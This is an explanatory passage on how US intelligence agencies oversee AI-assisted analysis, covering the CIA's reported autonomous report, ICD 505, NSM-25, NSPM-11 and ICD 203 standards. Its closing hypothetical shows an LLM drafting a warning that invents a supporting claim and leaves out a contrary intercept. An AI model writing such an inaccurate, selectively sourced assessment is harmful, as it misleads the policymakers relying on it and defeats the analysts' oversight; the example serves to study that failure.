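# Human oversight of AI-assisted intelligence analysis: reliability standards and analyst guidelines in national security agencies

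## How intelligence analysis is made and where AI enters

Human oversight of AI-assisted intelligence analysis is the set of rules and checks that intelligence agencies use to try to keep people responsible for what they tell governments when software has done part of the work. In intelligence analysis, people turn collected information into judgements about what foreign governments, armed groups and other actors are doing and may do next. In the United States, the agencies that collect and analyse intelligence form the intelligence community (IC). The Director of National Intelligence coordinates them, and the director's office (ODNI) issues directives that bind them all. These agencies have used machine learning for years to sort data and pictures. Since late 2022 they have also had access to capable large language models (LLMs), which generate text by predicting what comes next and can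 produce the kind of prose that analysts write.

Policymakers have to trust the intelligence services they rely on. *AI and Expertise*, written for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence by Martin, a counterintelligence analyst using a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's foreign policy deliberations or watch its missile systems firsthand, so they depend on an intelligence service to observe and interpret these things for them. An analyst who passes some of that work to an AI system delegates it a second time, and the policymaker may not know.

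### From a question to finished intelligence

Suppose an official preparing to meet a foreign prime minister asks whether the prime minister's coalition will last the year. In the collection stage, case officers ask recruited sources with access to the cabinet, other agencies intercept communications, and open-source officers follow the local press. In the processing stage, linguists translate the intercepts, imagery specialists label objects in satellite photographs, and databases index all the material. The analyst then receives raw reporting, which consists of individual items that nobody has yet weighed against one another.

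*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) describes the analyst's role in some detail. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington nonprofit that works on technology and national security, wrote it with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). They drew on published literature, expert consultations, and workshops held simultaneously in Washington and Canberra in November 2023 and February 2024. The study reports the views of experienced practitioners and technologists and does not measure how well any tool performed.

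On this account, analysts begin with triage, reading the day's reports and asking whether each one supports the existing line of analysis, changes it, or is interesting enough to keep. A new report can also change the weight of an old one. For example, last month's gossip about a quarrel between two ministers may carry more weight once one of them cancels a trip. If the analysis has changed enough to justify a new product, the analyst decides on a central argument, the evidence for it and the logic that connects them. A typical product relies on a few strong pieces of evidence.

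Analysts can also test their reasoning with structured techniques, which US agencies adopted more widely after the intelligence failures of the early 2000s. In an analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst compares several hypotheses (the coalition holds, it splits over the budget, the prime minister calls an early election) with the same evidence and looks for the one most consistent with it. In a key assumptions check, the analyst identifies the beliefs that the argument depends on, such as the belief that the smallest party prefers office to opposition. Both techniques take time, and many analysts skip them.

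The draft then goes to colleagues for coordination. Specialists on the country's economy or armed forces, sometimes in other agencies, check that it conveys their own current analysis accurately. It then goes through one or more layers of review by supervisors, managers, professional editors and, for some readers, executives. The reviewing manager asks whether the logic is clear, whether the draft meets the community's standards, and whether a policymaker could read a sentence in two ways. Managers also use review to train their staff. But they work largely from the draft itself, which doesn't show them when the analyst never saw a relevant report.

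The result is finished intelligence, an evaluated written judgement. The official reads it on a secure website or hears it from a briefer, decides what to do at the meeting, and sends back questions that start the next round. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the document does not show the alternative hypotheses the analyst considered or the source biases the analyst weighed. An official who reads that the coalition will probably survive has to trust that someone considered how it might collapse.

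### The points at which AI enters

AI can enter at almost every step of this process. Its influence on the judgement tends to grow as its output gets closer to the words the policymaker reads, although an early mistake can do as much damage as a late one.

Finding and sorting reports is the most modest use of AI. Software can rank incoming items, answer a search query, or flag a sudden spike in reporting that may mean trouble. Technologists and practitioners in the SCSP workshops both liked this use, and the study suggests that a model might weigh a large volume of material with less cherry-picking than a person committed to an existing view. But practitioners cautioned that a filter that keeps only the most relevant items also removes the tangential reading from which analysts build expertise and spot undervalued connections. In the coalition example, software might rank a dispute over a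 port contract as irrelevant until the party that wanted the contract leaves the coalition.

Analysts start to depend on the machine's wording when it translates for them. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, the National Security Agency's Human Language Technology program automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages, so analysts can triage millions of intercepted communications and concentrate on the relevant ones. An analyst who does not speak the language cannot easily tell from the translation whether a minister threatened to resign or said he had already decided to.

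Image recognition does similar work on pictures and video. According to the same piece, Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applied computer vision to operational imagery, changed the economics of this work because software can now review video continuously, a task people once did by hand. The piece also says that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, but it gives no example, so the claim is hard to assess. Still, the claim suggests that the most automated products may have come first from imagery, where the questions are narrower.

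Image classifiers and LLMs make different kinds of errors. A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, usually with a numerical score attached. It can label a fuel truck as a missile launcher or miss a launcher altogether, and testers can count both errors by running it on images whose contents they already know. Its error rate may rise sharply when conditions change, for instance with snow on the ground, a new sensor or unfamiliar camouflage. An LLM writes free text, and it can invent an event, attribute a real statement to the wrong person, or leave out the "unless" in a source's warning. It writes these errors in the same assured prose as everything else, so someone has to check each statement against the underlying reports. In 2024, SCSP described invented statements as a failing of early and some current models. Models have improved a good deal since, but errors in fluent text are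 still hard to spot. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

Summarising involves AI more deeply in the analyst's own work, because a summary determines what is emphasised. An analyst who is short of time may read only the summary, in which case the software has in effect selected the evidence. According to The Cipher Brief, the CIA's OSIRIS platform uses LLMs to summarise large volumes of open-source material and lets analysts put questions to a chatbot. In 2024 SCSP found that analytic managers had either banned generative AI or limited it to narrow tasks such as summarising, which seemed safe because the models could already do it well.

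LLMs can also propose explanations and scenarios. An analyst might ask for the ten likeliest causes of unrest in a country, or for what would follow if the head of state's approval fell below 30 per cent. The SCSP study argues that plausible answers matter more than explainable ones in such brainstorming. That is reasonable as long as the scenarios are used only for brainstorming. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup* warns that models generate many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong, and a plausible but unsupported hypothesis can easily end up in a draft.

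Using AI to draft key judgements is a larger step. These are the sentences at the top of a product that state its conclusions, and a busy official may read nothing else. Whoever drafts them chooses what to claim and how strongly. An analyst who edits a machine's draft can still change all of it, but starts from the draft's conclusion. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias.

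Software can also check a draft against the agency's standards, looking for missing sources, logical fallacies or unclear wording. The effect of this apparently clerical help depends on how managers respond to it. According to the SCSP study, agencies should need fewer layers of management review if authors can run their own checks on sourcing and analysis. One private-sector participant warned that the job of first- and second-line supervisors would need rethinking. Participants described review as a core function but also called it inefficient and time-consuming. Automated checks make the product safer when they supplement a manager's review, but using them to replace the manager removes someone who might doubt the argument for reasons not covered by any checklist.

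In the most automated case, the AI system writes the whole report. The workshop participants in 2023 and 2024 agreed that generative AI would not replace human analysts for the time being. About two years later, the CIA announced that it had used AI to generate a report.

### What the CIA disclosed in April 2026

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said at an SCSP event in Washington on 9 April 2026 that the agency had recently used AI to create its first autonomous intelligence report. He said the CIA had tested 300 AI projects in the previous year, including work on large datasets and translation, and would build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within a couple of years. Politico reported his remarks, and Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026) reproduces that report.

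Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* quotes Ellis as saying that the technology "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He said it would help with basic tasks, which he listed as drafting key judgments, editing for clarity and comparing drafts against tradecraft standards. Drafting a key judgment is hard to separate from thinking, so his assurance depends heavily on how much an analyst changes what the co-worker supplies. Ellis added that within a decade the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", and officers would manage teams of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. He said the agency planned to ensure that "human beings are the ones making key decisions".

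Published accounts disagree about how much people contributed to the report. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays Politico, calls it fully autonomous. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says it had no human involvement, then softens this to say it "may be" the first of its kind. Defense One says only that the agency used AI to generate a report. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the host's summary of the day, calls it the CIA's first "AI-assisted" report. The difference matters because a person makes the judgements in an AI-assisted product, whereas the content of an AI-only product rests solely on the machine's output. The word "autonomous" suggests an AI-only product, but the host's wording allows for human involvement at some stage.

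None of these accounts reveals the report's subject, who read it, whether an analyst or manager checked it before delivery, or whether it left the agency at all. They could describe a small step, such as an automated digest of foreign newspapers that analysts read as an experiment, or a very large one, such as a judgement about an adversary's intentions that went to the White House without review.

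Later statements have not settled the matter, and no official appears to have given a fuller public account by early October 2026. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said on 30 June that the CIA would take "smart risks" with new technology and could not wait for a risk-free approach, and that "only people can decide which path to follow". He did not mention the report. Ellis spoke again at a cybersecurity conference on 8 September, where he called for a more technology-focused workforce and different intelligence targets to compete with China, according to MeriTalk.

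### What "reliable" can mean

Officials and engineers often promise that AI-assisted analysis will be reliable, and they can mean at least three things by it.

- **A reliable source** has a record of reporting accurately. An analyst who judges a cabinet minister's aide asks how often the aide has been right, what the aide could have known, and what the aide might gain by lying.
- **A reliable system** performs as its users require under stated conditions. A translation tool may handle news broadcasts well and fail on a crackling phone call in dialect, so a claim that it is reliable means little without the conditions.
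- **A reliable judgement** comes from an analyst or agency whose judgements prove right as often as claimed. If analysts give a 70 per cent chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy should happen. Specialists call this match calibration, and it shows only over many judgements.

The source, the software and the analyst's judgment can each be unreliable even when the other two are sound. If an aide serving as a source lies and the software translates the lie perfectly, only the source was unreliable. An analyst with honest sources and excellent software can still overstate the odds that a coalition will survive.

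The SCSP study shows how easily the meanings can be confused. It suggests that when AI systems find patterns that no person can verify by hand, agencies may need to treat the AI as a source, much like a human one, and assess it on its past performance and the context in which it operates. People would spot-check randomly selected inputs or look for corroboration elsewhere. This approach is useful because somebody would have to keep a record of the system's mistakes, but the comparison with a human source has two weaknesses. First, a model that summarises five reports adds no new observations, so an analyst who counts its answer as a sixth piece of evidence counts the same evidence twice. Second, the study advises agencies to plan for several model updates a year, and one version's record may not hold for the next. Agencies have to establish a system's reliability by testing it under known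 conditions, and repeat the tests when the system changes.

### How much is left to the person

"Human oversight" also covers arrangements that differ in what a person can still prevent. In the strongest, a person makes the judgement. The analyst on the coalition question may use AI to find and translate reports, but reads the important ones and reaches the conclusion. In a weaker arrangement, the AI system proposes the conclusion and a person approves it before it goes out. Approval can be a strong safeguard, but only if the reviewer has the evidence and time to reject the draft. In the weakest, a person can inspect the product only after it has reached its reader. Inspectors can then correct the record and fix the system, but the official may already have acted.

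Pressure for speed pushes towards the weaker forms. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, an analyst may get a machine-generated correlation in seconds, then wait hours or days for coordination, source validation and approval. The article calls for agencies to redesign those steps, and gives the hypothetical example of an ambassador who questions an AI system and receives a validated assessment within the half hour before a meeting. It does not explain who would validate the assessment. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), another *Studies in Intelligence* article, proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination should happen at the same time, which would leave no obvious pause for a manager to read a draft.

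The same disagreement arose in the SCSP workshops over whether policymakers should question an AI system directly. Technologists saw this as a natural extension of letting customers search finished products. Practitioners were wary because, even if the system drew only on finished intelligence, its answer would be a new text that no editor or manager had read. They wanted it held to the same standards as an analyst's writing. According to SCSP's summary, Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive who spoke at the April 2026 event, took a similar position, saying that analysts should experiment broadly without exposing policymakers to unrefined outputs. His rule would require a person to approve an output before a policymaker receives it. Ellis's promise that people will make the key decisions does not require this, because an official who acts on an unreviewed machine report has also made a decision.

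## Who must answer for AI-assisted analysis

When an AI-assisted assessment turns out to be wrong, someone in the agency should have to explain why. The US has been developing rules on who that is since 2020. Under an ODNI directive, intelligence personnel are still accountable for analysis they produce with AI. But in June 2026 the White House rescinded the document that set extra checks for analysis produced by AI alone, and no replacement appears to be public as of early October 2026.

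### The ethics principles of 2020

In 2020, ODNI published its *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, with a longer guide to applying them. The six principles commit agencies to acting lawfully, being transparent and accountable, staying objective, keeping people at the centre, making systems secure, and drawing on science. Agencies promise mechanisms to "identify responsibilities and provide accountability" for AI and its outcomes, and they promise to temper AI's suggestions with human judgement, especially when an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights. The principles guide how agencies apply other rules but do not modify any law, order or policy.

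ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) is more practical. It consists mostly of questions for people who build, buy or use AI, and ODNI describes it as "not a checklist". Several questions concern what it calls the accountable human, including whether that person knows they have been given the role, what qualifications it requires, how accountability passes to somebody else, and what the person must know about the system to judge its accuracy. Another question raises the possibility that adding an accountable person may introduce new biases.

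In the coalition assessment, a technical team chose the model, a manager approved its use, and the analyst relied on the model's summary of the intercepts. If the summary left out a minister's condition for staying in government, all three contributed to the mistake. The guide prompts them to settle in advance who will answer for such a mistake, but does not tell them what to decide. In ODNI's scheme, how much a person should be involved depends on the risk.

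Allied agencies have published similar statements. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, committed itself to fairness, empowerment, transparency and accountability in a 2021 paper on the ethics of AI. The Australian Signals Directorate's principles include enabling human decision-making, which relates more closely to the analyst's own position. Canada's Communications Security Establishment emphasized responsible and secure use in its 2025 AI strategy. These are public commitments to values, and readers cannot tell from them who answers for a particular report. The United States went into more detail in October 2024.

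### The 2024 rules on AI-only analysis

On 24 October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which applies mainly to government rather than the private sector, according to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, contained the working rules. The Framework covered AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence systems.

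It had two provisions on analysis. The first, in a list of prohibited uses, barred agencies from disseminating reports or intelligence analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without a warning that made this clear to readers. The second presumed AI to be "high-impact" when it was the sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence. High-impact uses were allowed only with extra safeguards.

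The prohibition was therefore narrower than it looks. An agency could send the president a report written entirely by a machine if the report carried a proper warning and, for finished intelligence, the agency had put the safeguards in place. The warning rule also covered reports that were not finished intelligence, so an automated digest of foreign newspapers would have needed a warning too.

Both provisions applied only when AI was the sole basis or means, and the 2024 Framework set no test for how much human work would change that. Suppose an analyst reads a machine-written assessment of the coalition, corrects the name of a party and sends it on. The agency could argue that a person had contributed, so neither provision applied, even though the conclusion, the choice of evidence and nearly all the wording came from the machine. A broader definition gave some protection by also counting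 AI use as high-impact if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create significant risks to national security, among other things. An assessment that led a government to move troops might have met that definition even after heavy editing, but a routine update on a coalition probably would not have.

High-impact status came with a long list of duties, which agencies had to start following within 180 days, by 22 April 2025. The main ones required an agency to:

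- write down the system's purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and drop the idea if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks;
- assess the data behind the system, or get a sufficient description from the supplier if it could not see the data;
- test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it;
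- look for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias;
- train and assess the operators, and take steps against automation bias;
- establish who was accountable for decisions based on the AI, with a route to senior leaders for approval;
- give staff a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses, and keep monitoring the system after its release.

The 2024 Framework also spread responsibility beyond the analyst. It required agencies to identify who assessed the risks at each stage and to hold developers, operators and users accountable for their own contributions. This is fairer than holding only the analyst responsible, since the analyst usually has no way to find out that a model was trained on poor data.

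An agency's chief AI officer could waive safeguards for a particular application after consulting civil liberties officers or other relevant officials. The officer had to find in writing that a safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. Much could depend on what an official regarded as unacceptable. But a waiver lasted at most a year unless renewed, and the officer could not delegate the decision. The department head and the president's national security adviser had to be told of a waiver within three days, and the Director of National Intelligence had to publish a yearly count of waivers for the IC. The waiver power covered only the safeguards, not the ban on sending out AI-only analysis without a warning.

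These rules were still in force when the CIA disclosed its autonomous report in April 2026. If the report was AI-only and went out as finished intelligence, the agency had to warn its readers and should have completed the safeguards or obtained waivers. Public accounts do not establish whether it did, and a person may have contributed enough to the report that neither provision applied.

### What Directive 505 added

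The IC received its own directive on AI on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration, when Avril Haines signed Intelligence Community Directive 505 (ICD 505), *Artificial Intelligence* (ODNI, 2025). It contains the plainest statement on responsibility in any of these documents, which is that IC personnel remain "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that they derive from AI.

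The clause makes no exception for an analyst who relied in good faith on a tool the agency supplied. It also doesn't specify which "personnel" must answer. A finished product passes through an analyst, colleagues, managers and editors, any of whom might have caught an error. Each agency has to set up its own process for identifying who is accountable when AI produces unexpected, inaccurate or unintentionally biased results, so two agencies could hold different people responsible for the same mistake.

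ICD 505 also established a line of officials to manage AI. The Director of National Intelligence designates a chief AI officer for the whole IC, who issues common guidance, answers for the directive's implementation and chairs a council of agency AI officers. Each agency head designates that agency's officer, who should have the authority to speak for the agency on AI, enough expertise to do the job, and an understanding of privacy and civil liberties. The officer oversees each AI system until the agency retires it.

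The AI officer answers for managing the tool, and the analyst answers for the analysis. This division may be unfair when the tool causes an error. If the officer approved a translation model that fails on a regional dialect, the analyst who quoted the translation may have to explain the failure. Other parts of ICD 505 reduce the unfairness by requiring testing, audits and a model registry, and by letting personnel reject AI findings.

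Under ODNI's waiver process, an agency may exempt a system from minimum safeguards but must report each waiver or renewal to the IC's chief AI officer within three days. That officer passes the report to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. Agencies also keep an inventory of waivers and restricted uses. ICD 505 does not state its own grounds or time limit for waivers. The 2024 Framework included both.

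ICD 505 separately exempts free public AI tools from most of its requirements if intelligence personnel access them on the same terms as the public, no agency has modified them, and their use is lawful and within policy. An analyst who pastes a foreign newspaper article into such a chatbot therefore falls outside the directive's responsibility clause and its duty to tell recipients about AI. If the agency buys a subscription to the same chatbot on special terms, both requirements apply. Other analytic and security rules still govern the work, and an analyst cannot put a secret intercept into a public website. But the exemption could matter for open-source analysis, which involves plenty of material that is not secret.

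Agencies must follow the section of ICD 505 on managing AI risk even when they use free tools covered by the exemption. That section took its minimum content from NSM-25 and the 2024 Framework.

### The break in June 2026

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a new memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the 2024 Framework, but the Framework was written to fulfil a requirement of NSM-25, so "associated guidance" presumably includes it. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* also reports that the memorandum rescinds Biden's AI national security framework.

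ICD 505 is a harder case, but the better reading is that it remains in force. It states that it advances the goals of NSM-25, so it could arguably count as associated guidance too. But it rests on the National Security Act and other authorities that NSPM-11 leaves in place. The memorandum also orders intelligence agency heads to update their policies once new guidance arrives, which suggests that existing policies continue in the meantime.

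Yet parts of the surviving directive point to rules that the president has withdrawn.

| Part of ICD 505 | Where its content comes from | Likely position after NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel answer for analysis | ICD 505 itself | Still in force |
| AI officers and their council | ICD 505 itself | Still in force |
| Notice to recipients about AI | ICD 505 itself | Still in force |
| Impact assessments | NSM-25, the 2024 Framework and ODNI privacy guidance | Only the ODNI guidance clearly remains |
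| Use restrictions and minimum safeguards | NSM-25 and the 2024 Framework | Uncertain |
| Reporting of waivers | ICD 505 itself | Still in force, but it is unclear which safeguards an agency would need to waive |

Whether the 2024 safeguards still bind intelligence agencies depends partly on what ODNI did between January 2025 and June 2026. ICD 505 instructed the IC's chief AI officer to create a risk management framework that would incorporate the 2024 restrictions and safeguards. If the officer issued a framework that reproduced their text, they may still bind agencies as IC rules until withdrawn. If the framework only referred agencies to the 2024 text, much less is left to enforce. A lawyer might also argue that ICD 505 preserved the 2024 rules as they stood when Haines signed the directive. Few agency lawyers would want to rely on that argument, because it would keep safeguards that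 the president had just rescinded in force for intelligence agencies alone.

The only section of ICD 505 that applied to free public AI tools has lost its main source of content, so an analyst using a free chatbot may have no detailed AI-specific safeguards to follow under the directive.

### Whether anything has filled the gap

ODNI could repair ICD 505 with a short revision. The published text has had only a technical amendment, to reflect Trump's January 2025 orders on diversity programmes and other matters. No later revision was public by September 2026, though one could exist, since the public copy sits on an archived site that ODNI no longer updates. Defense One (2026) reported in March that ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards to speed AI adoption, but it is unclear whether this work would change who answers for analysis. Any revision would fall to Jay Clayton, the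 Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump has also chosen to lead a federal AI task force, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

A new governance policy for AI in national security systems is the more important missing piece. In NSPM-11, the White House gave the head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), together with the Committee on National Security Systems, 90 days to issue one, until 3 September 2026. There is no public sign that they did, so they may have missed the deadline or issued the policy without publishing it. The White House also called for a classified annex within the same period.

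One clue to the policy's likely content is that NSPM-11 directs the drafters to make it as consistent as appropriate with the rules for other federal systems, such as OMB's memorandum M-25-21. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has already revised its AI directive, which covers its intelligence elements, and adopted a definition of high-impact AI that refers to M-25-21. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the definition covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on areas such as civil rights, privacy, public services, health and safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Human oversight is mandatory for those uses.

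A machine-written judgement about a foreign coalition does not fit easily into that definition, because it may shape a president's thinking without being the principal basis for any decision about a person's rights or benefits. Unless the drafters restore a specific line on finished intelligence, the new policy could require closer supervision of an AI-based benefits decision than of an AI-only assessment for the president.

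ODNI's website can give the impression that the 2024 rules have returned. In July 2026, its *AI Ethics* page listed the two ethics documents from 2020, the 2024 Framework, and interim guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many AI tools depend. AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024) describes the interim guidance as a proposed document on lawful acquisition and information about US persons, so the guidance has little bearing on who answers for a judgement. By the autumn, ODNI listed the same four documents with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI".

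This looks like a renaming rather than a reissue. On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to use the new terms in policy documents and on websites (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI. Apart from the new terms, the wording of ODNI's list is identical. Reissuing the 2024 Framework would have reversed part of NSPM-11 and presumably required the White House's agreement. It is more puzzling that ODNI still listed the Framework in July, a month after it was rescinded. ODNI may have neglected the page or may still find the document useful as advice, but listing it does not make it binding again.

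### What binds an analyst now

Suppose that in October 2026 an analyst asks a model on the agency's network to write the whole coalition assessment, reads the result and decides to send it forward. ICD 505 makes IC personnel answerable for it and calls for notice to the recipient, with some security exceptions. The IC's ordinary analytic standards also apply. So do the agency's internal rules, including any that copied the 2024 safeguards, until the agency changes them. But the analyst can no longer be confident that an IC-wide rule requires a risk assessment, a realistic test and clear lines of accountability before such a product goes out.

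The 2020 ethics documents are more likely to still apply, because they predate NSM-25 and so can hardly be guidance associated with it. ODNI requires agencies to follow them, or successor documents, when designing safeguards for privacy and civil liberties. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the US Code, the Director of National Intelligence also has a statutory duty to make AI policies that follow ODNI's ethics guidance. A presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute. However, the guidance consists largely of open questions, so a manager can ask an analyst who is accountable but would struggle to enforce a particular answer.

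Under NSPM-11's accountability clause, commanders, directors and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting a set of obligations. These forbid agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and require them to respect civil liberties and privacy law. They do not cover whether an assessment of a foreign government was sound. The White House addresses the reliability of AI systems separately, through testing and other technical measures.

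An agency head answers for whether the agency used AI lawfully, and personnel answer under ICD 505 for the analysis they drew from it. When a judgement turns out to be wrong, the second duty matters more than the first, and it rests on a single clause in ICD 505, which ODNI has instructions to update.

### The dispute over the new approach

The administration argues mainly for speed. The White House contends that its predecessors slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors built AI for their own intelligence services, and it wants national security staff to have the most advanced models "without delay". Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that agencies will use these systems responsibly, but Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the policy a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

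Approving AI models faster could make analysis more reliable. Developers release better models every few months, so an agency that spends a year approving one may leave its analysts with a tool that makes more mistakes than newer models. CIA Director John Ratcliffe uses similar reasoning to argue for "smart risks."

It is less convincing as an argument against the particular safeguards on AI-only analysis. The 2024 rules did not require all the checks for ordinary search or translation, and an agency could obtain a waiver if a safeguard seriously impeded critical work. Supporters of NSPM-11 could reply that agencies had to review every use to find out whether it was high-impact, and that cautious officials would have treated doubtful cases as high-impact. That is plausible, but the memorandum gives no figure for the delay the old rules caused.

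The White House also wants agencies to buy from several vendors. Depending on one company is risky if it can withdraw a model or change it without warning. NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially modify a system they rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help analysts, since an unannounced update could change how a tool translates or summarises. The CIA has set up an Office of Corporate Partnerships that has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026).

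The drawback of using several models is that each has its own weaknesses. An agency with four models has to test all four, and the analyst who must answer for the result has to know which one tends to drop a source's caveats. The White House ordered common testing methods and a training curriculum within 120 days, by 3 October. Their usefulness will depend on whether analysts receive them before the new models arrive.

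NSPM-11 is tougher on suppliers than on officials. As far as the law permits, agencies must seek to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head who wants an exception must report it personally, and the exception can last no more than a year. In a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's broad policies to become contract terms. NSPM-11 sets no comparable penalty for an official who relies on an untested tool.

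The administration relies on the chain of command for accountability. An agency head can stop a project and answers to an elected president. This is better than having several boards approve a system while nobody feels responsible for it. But the head of a large agency cannot read every assessment, and may learn that a tool was unreliable only after a policymaker has acted on its output.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Under the memorandum, existing law still applies, and the new governance policy is supposed to include implementation and reporting requirements. But the memorandum rescinded the 2024 safeguards immediately, while the new policy was due within 90 days.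 The administration could have avoided a gap by keeping the old safeguards until their replacement was ready.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, takes a more mixed view. It credits the memorandum with some strengths, finds gaps in it and discusses what Congress should do next. Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings. Defenders of NSPM-11 can argue that agency heads already must answer to Congress, and that an outside regulator would know less about the mission. But members of Congress can only ask about a practice if they learn of it. The yearly public count of waivers in the 2024 Framework would at least have shown them how often agencies were setting safeguards aside.

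Since September, the DHS directive has allowed the department's chief AI officer to waive any of its requirements, including prohibitions. The officer must coordinate with relevant officials, document the reasons, and stay within the law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that the power comes with no independent review by privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center doubts that the legal limits will restrain a capable officer, who could always put together a justification. The written reasons would at least give an inspector something to examine later, but only if someone tells the inspector about the waiver.

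## The standards an analytic product must meet

US intelligence agencies must hold a machine-written assessment to the same standards as one an analyst wrote. Those standards come from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which covers every IC agency's analytic products and does not mention AI. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the current version in January 2015. Later amendments made the official who handles analysts' complaints more independent and required yearly training in the standards.

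### Why the directive exists

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, several US agencies held pieces of information about the plotters that nobody put together. A year later, the agencies read too much into limited evidence about Iraq. Their National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment for the country's leaders, judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons after the invasion. Analysts had long assumed that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons, and this assumption shaped how they interpreted ambiguous evidence. Their claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from one informant, who later admitted inventing the story.

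Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces ICD 203 to that law. He is a US government intelligence analyst who wrote the paper on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center. Under the act, someone had to be responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was timely, objective, independent of politics, based on all available sources and written with proper tradecraft. ODNI issued the first ICD 203 in 2007, and its five analytic standards follow the wording of the law closely:

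- **Objectivity.** Analysts must be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning, use techniques that reveal bias, and consider contrary information. Earlier judgements should not hold them back when new developments call for a change.
- **Independence from political consideration.** Nobody may distort an assessment, or shape it, to advocate for a particular audience, agenda or policy.
- **Timeliness.** The analysis must reach its customers while they can still act on it.
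- **Use of all available sources.** Analysts should draw on all relevant information, identify important gaps and work with collectors to fill them.
- **Tradecraft.** The product must apply nine further standards, which deal with what appears in the text.

Software can help with timeliness and breadth. Objectivity is harder to delegate because ICD 203 describes it as something a person does by monitoring their own reasoning.

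The nine tradecraft standards require a product to:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its major judgements;
3. distinguish the underlying information from assumptions and judgements;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. be relevant to its customers and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how its judgements have changed or stayed the same;
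8. make accurate judgements;
9. use visual information where appropriate.

Agencies apply all of these standards in proportion to a product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers, so a two-paragraph warning does not need everything that a forty-page estimate does.

### A machine-written warning, tested

Suppose an LLM on an agency's network has processed forty reports about two invented countries, Torvia and Velmark. An analyst asks for a short warning, and the model produces this:

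> Torvia is likely to carry out a limited incursion into Velmark within the next month. Two Torvian brigades have moved to within 40 kilometres of the border since 3 March, and a field hospital joined them on 9 March. Torvia sends medical units forward only when it expects combat. The deployment could instead be an exercise, or an attempt to gain leverage in the April trade talks, but its size makes both less likely. An incursion would threaten the railway that supplies US troops in Velmark. This assessment is more serious than the one we issued in February.

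The forty reports only partly support what the model wrote. Satellite images confirm where the brigades are. The claim about the field hospital comes from a single informant, a member of a Torvian exile group that hopes for foreign intervention, and he described six ambulances and some tents. The model added the sentence about medical units and combat, which no report supports. It also left out an intercept in which a Torvian officer booked trains to take both brigades home on 25 March.

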